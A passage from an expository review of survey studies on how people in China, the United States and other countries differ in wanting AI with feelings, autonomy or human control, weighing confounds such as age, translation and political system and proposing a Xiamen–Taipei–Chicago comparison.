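| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an active AI (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column gives the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between the three groups. About 82% of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI with feelings and 76% preferred one with autonomy, compared with 24% and 28% of the European Americans. The difference over control is much smaller. The Chinese average is still well above the middle of the scale, so these respondents also wanted people to be in charge. A preference for a talkative home assistant also doesn't show whether someone thinks governments should restrict superintelligence.

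Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it leaves the cause open. They measured models of the self only in a pilot study with different participants, who chose among pictures of a person and an environment influencing each other. They therefore can't show that people with a more interdependent self were the ones who wanted connection. The Chinese respondents were also almost nine years younger on average than the European Americans, more often male and better off relative to their compatriots. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for these factors and for familiarity with AI, but no such adjustment can account for the groups living under different governments and seeing different news.

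The African American participants live under the same federal government as the European Americans, yet they cared more about connecting with AI. Something other than the political system must explain that difference. Culture is a reasonable candidate, but so are different experiences of American institutions.

There seems to be no published replication, but newer studies have addressed related questions. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each system had four ethical features from a list of eleven, and each person made eleven choices. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight people gave each feature. Privacy came first overall, but the Chinese respondents gave it much less weight than the others did and put justice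 and transparency first.

The practical difference is small. By the study's formula, about 56% of Germans and 52% of Chinese respondents would choose a system that protected their privacy over one that was otherwise the same. The Chinese weights were also lower for most of the other principles. Careless or hesitant answers reduce all the weights in this kind of analysis, and the Chinese respondents came from a different survey company. But carelessness alone would not have moved privacy out of first place, so there may be a real difference in priorities.

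Translation could also explain why Chinese respondents gave low weight to "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm. The German heading means "no harm", but the Chinese heading, *wu eyi*, means "without malice". Although the text underneath mentioned safety, a patient skimming the headings might care less about whether a medical program is malicious than about whether it hurts her.

Ge and colleagues give both Japan and China as examples of cultures in which objects can seem alive. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of chatbot users in ten countries, not including China, casts doubt on a general East Asian pattern. On average, users in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States rated the chatbot as less humanlike (3.29) than users in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98). The first four countries are richer,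 which may matter more than whether they are Eastern or Western. But the study does not refute Ge and colleagues, who point out that people can treat an AI as active without thinking of it as human.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), the largest of these studies, used World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 places. It sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI, and then compared how many in each group thought AI was good for humanity. Among those who gave an opinion, the share ranged from 49% to 62%. Differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers, so knowing someone's group would barely help predict their opinion.

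The belief that science and technology make the world better predicted opinions of AI much more accurately than these groups did. Flanders and Nungsari also found no separate Confucian bloc. When they grouped the 24 places by values, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan ended up with Sweden, Greece and the United States. The survey did not include mainland China, and it cannot rule out an influence from particular traditions, since people with similar general values may still disagree about using robots to care for aged parents. About 12% of respondents said they had never heard of AI, so those who gave an opinion may not be representative, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt.

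Adding the mainland would better test whether culture is a cause. Xiamen and Taipei share two languages and the same classics, but have had different governments since 1949. Researchers could ask people of similar age, income and experience with AI in both cities how much control they want over it, and ask the same of people in Chicago. If the shared culture matters most, Taipei's answers should be closer to Xiamen's than to Chicago's. If they are closer to Chicago's, the political system and the news people see are more likely explanations.
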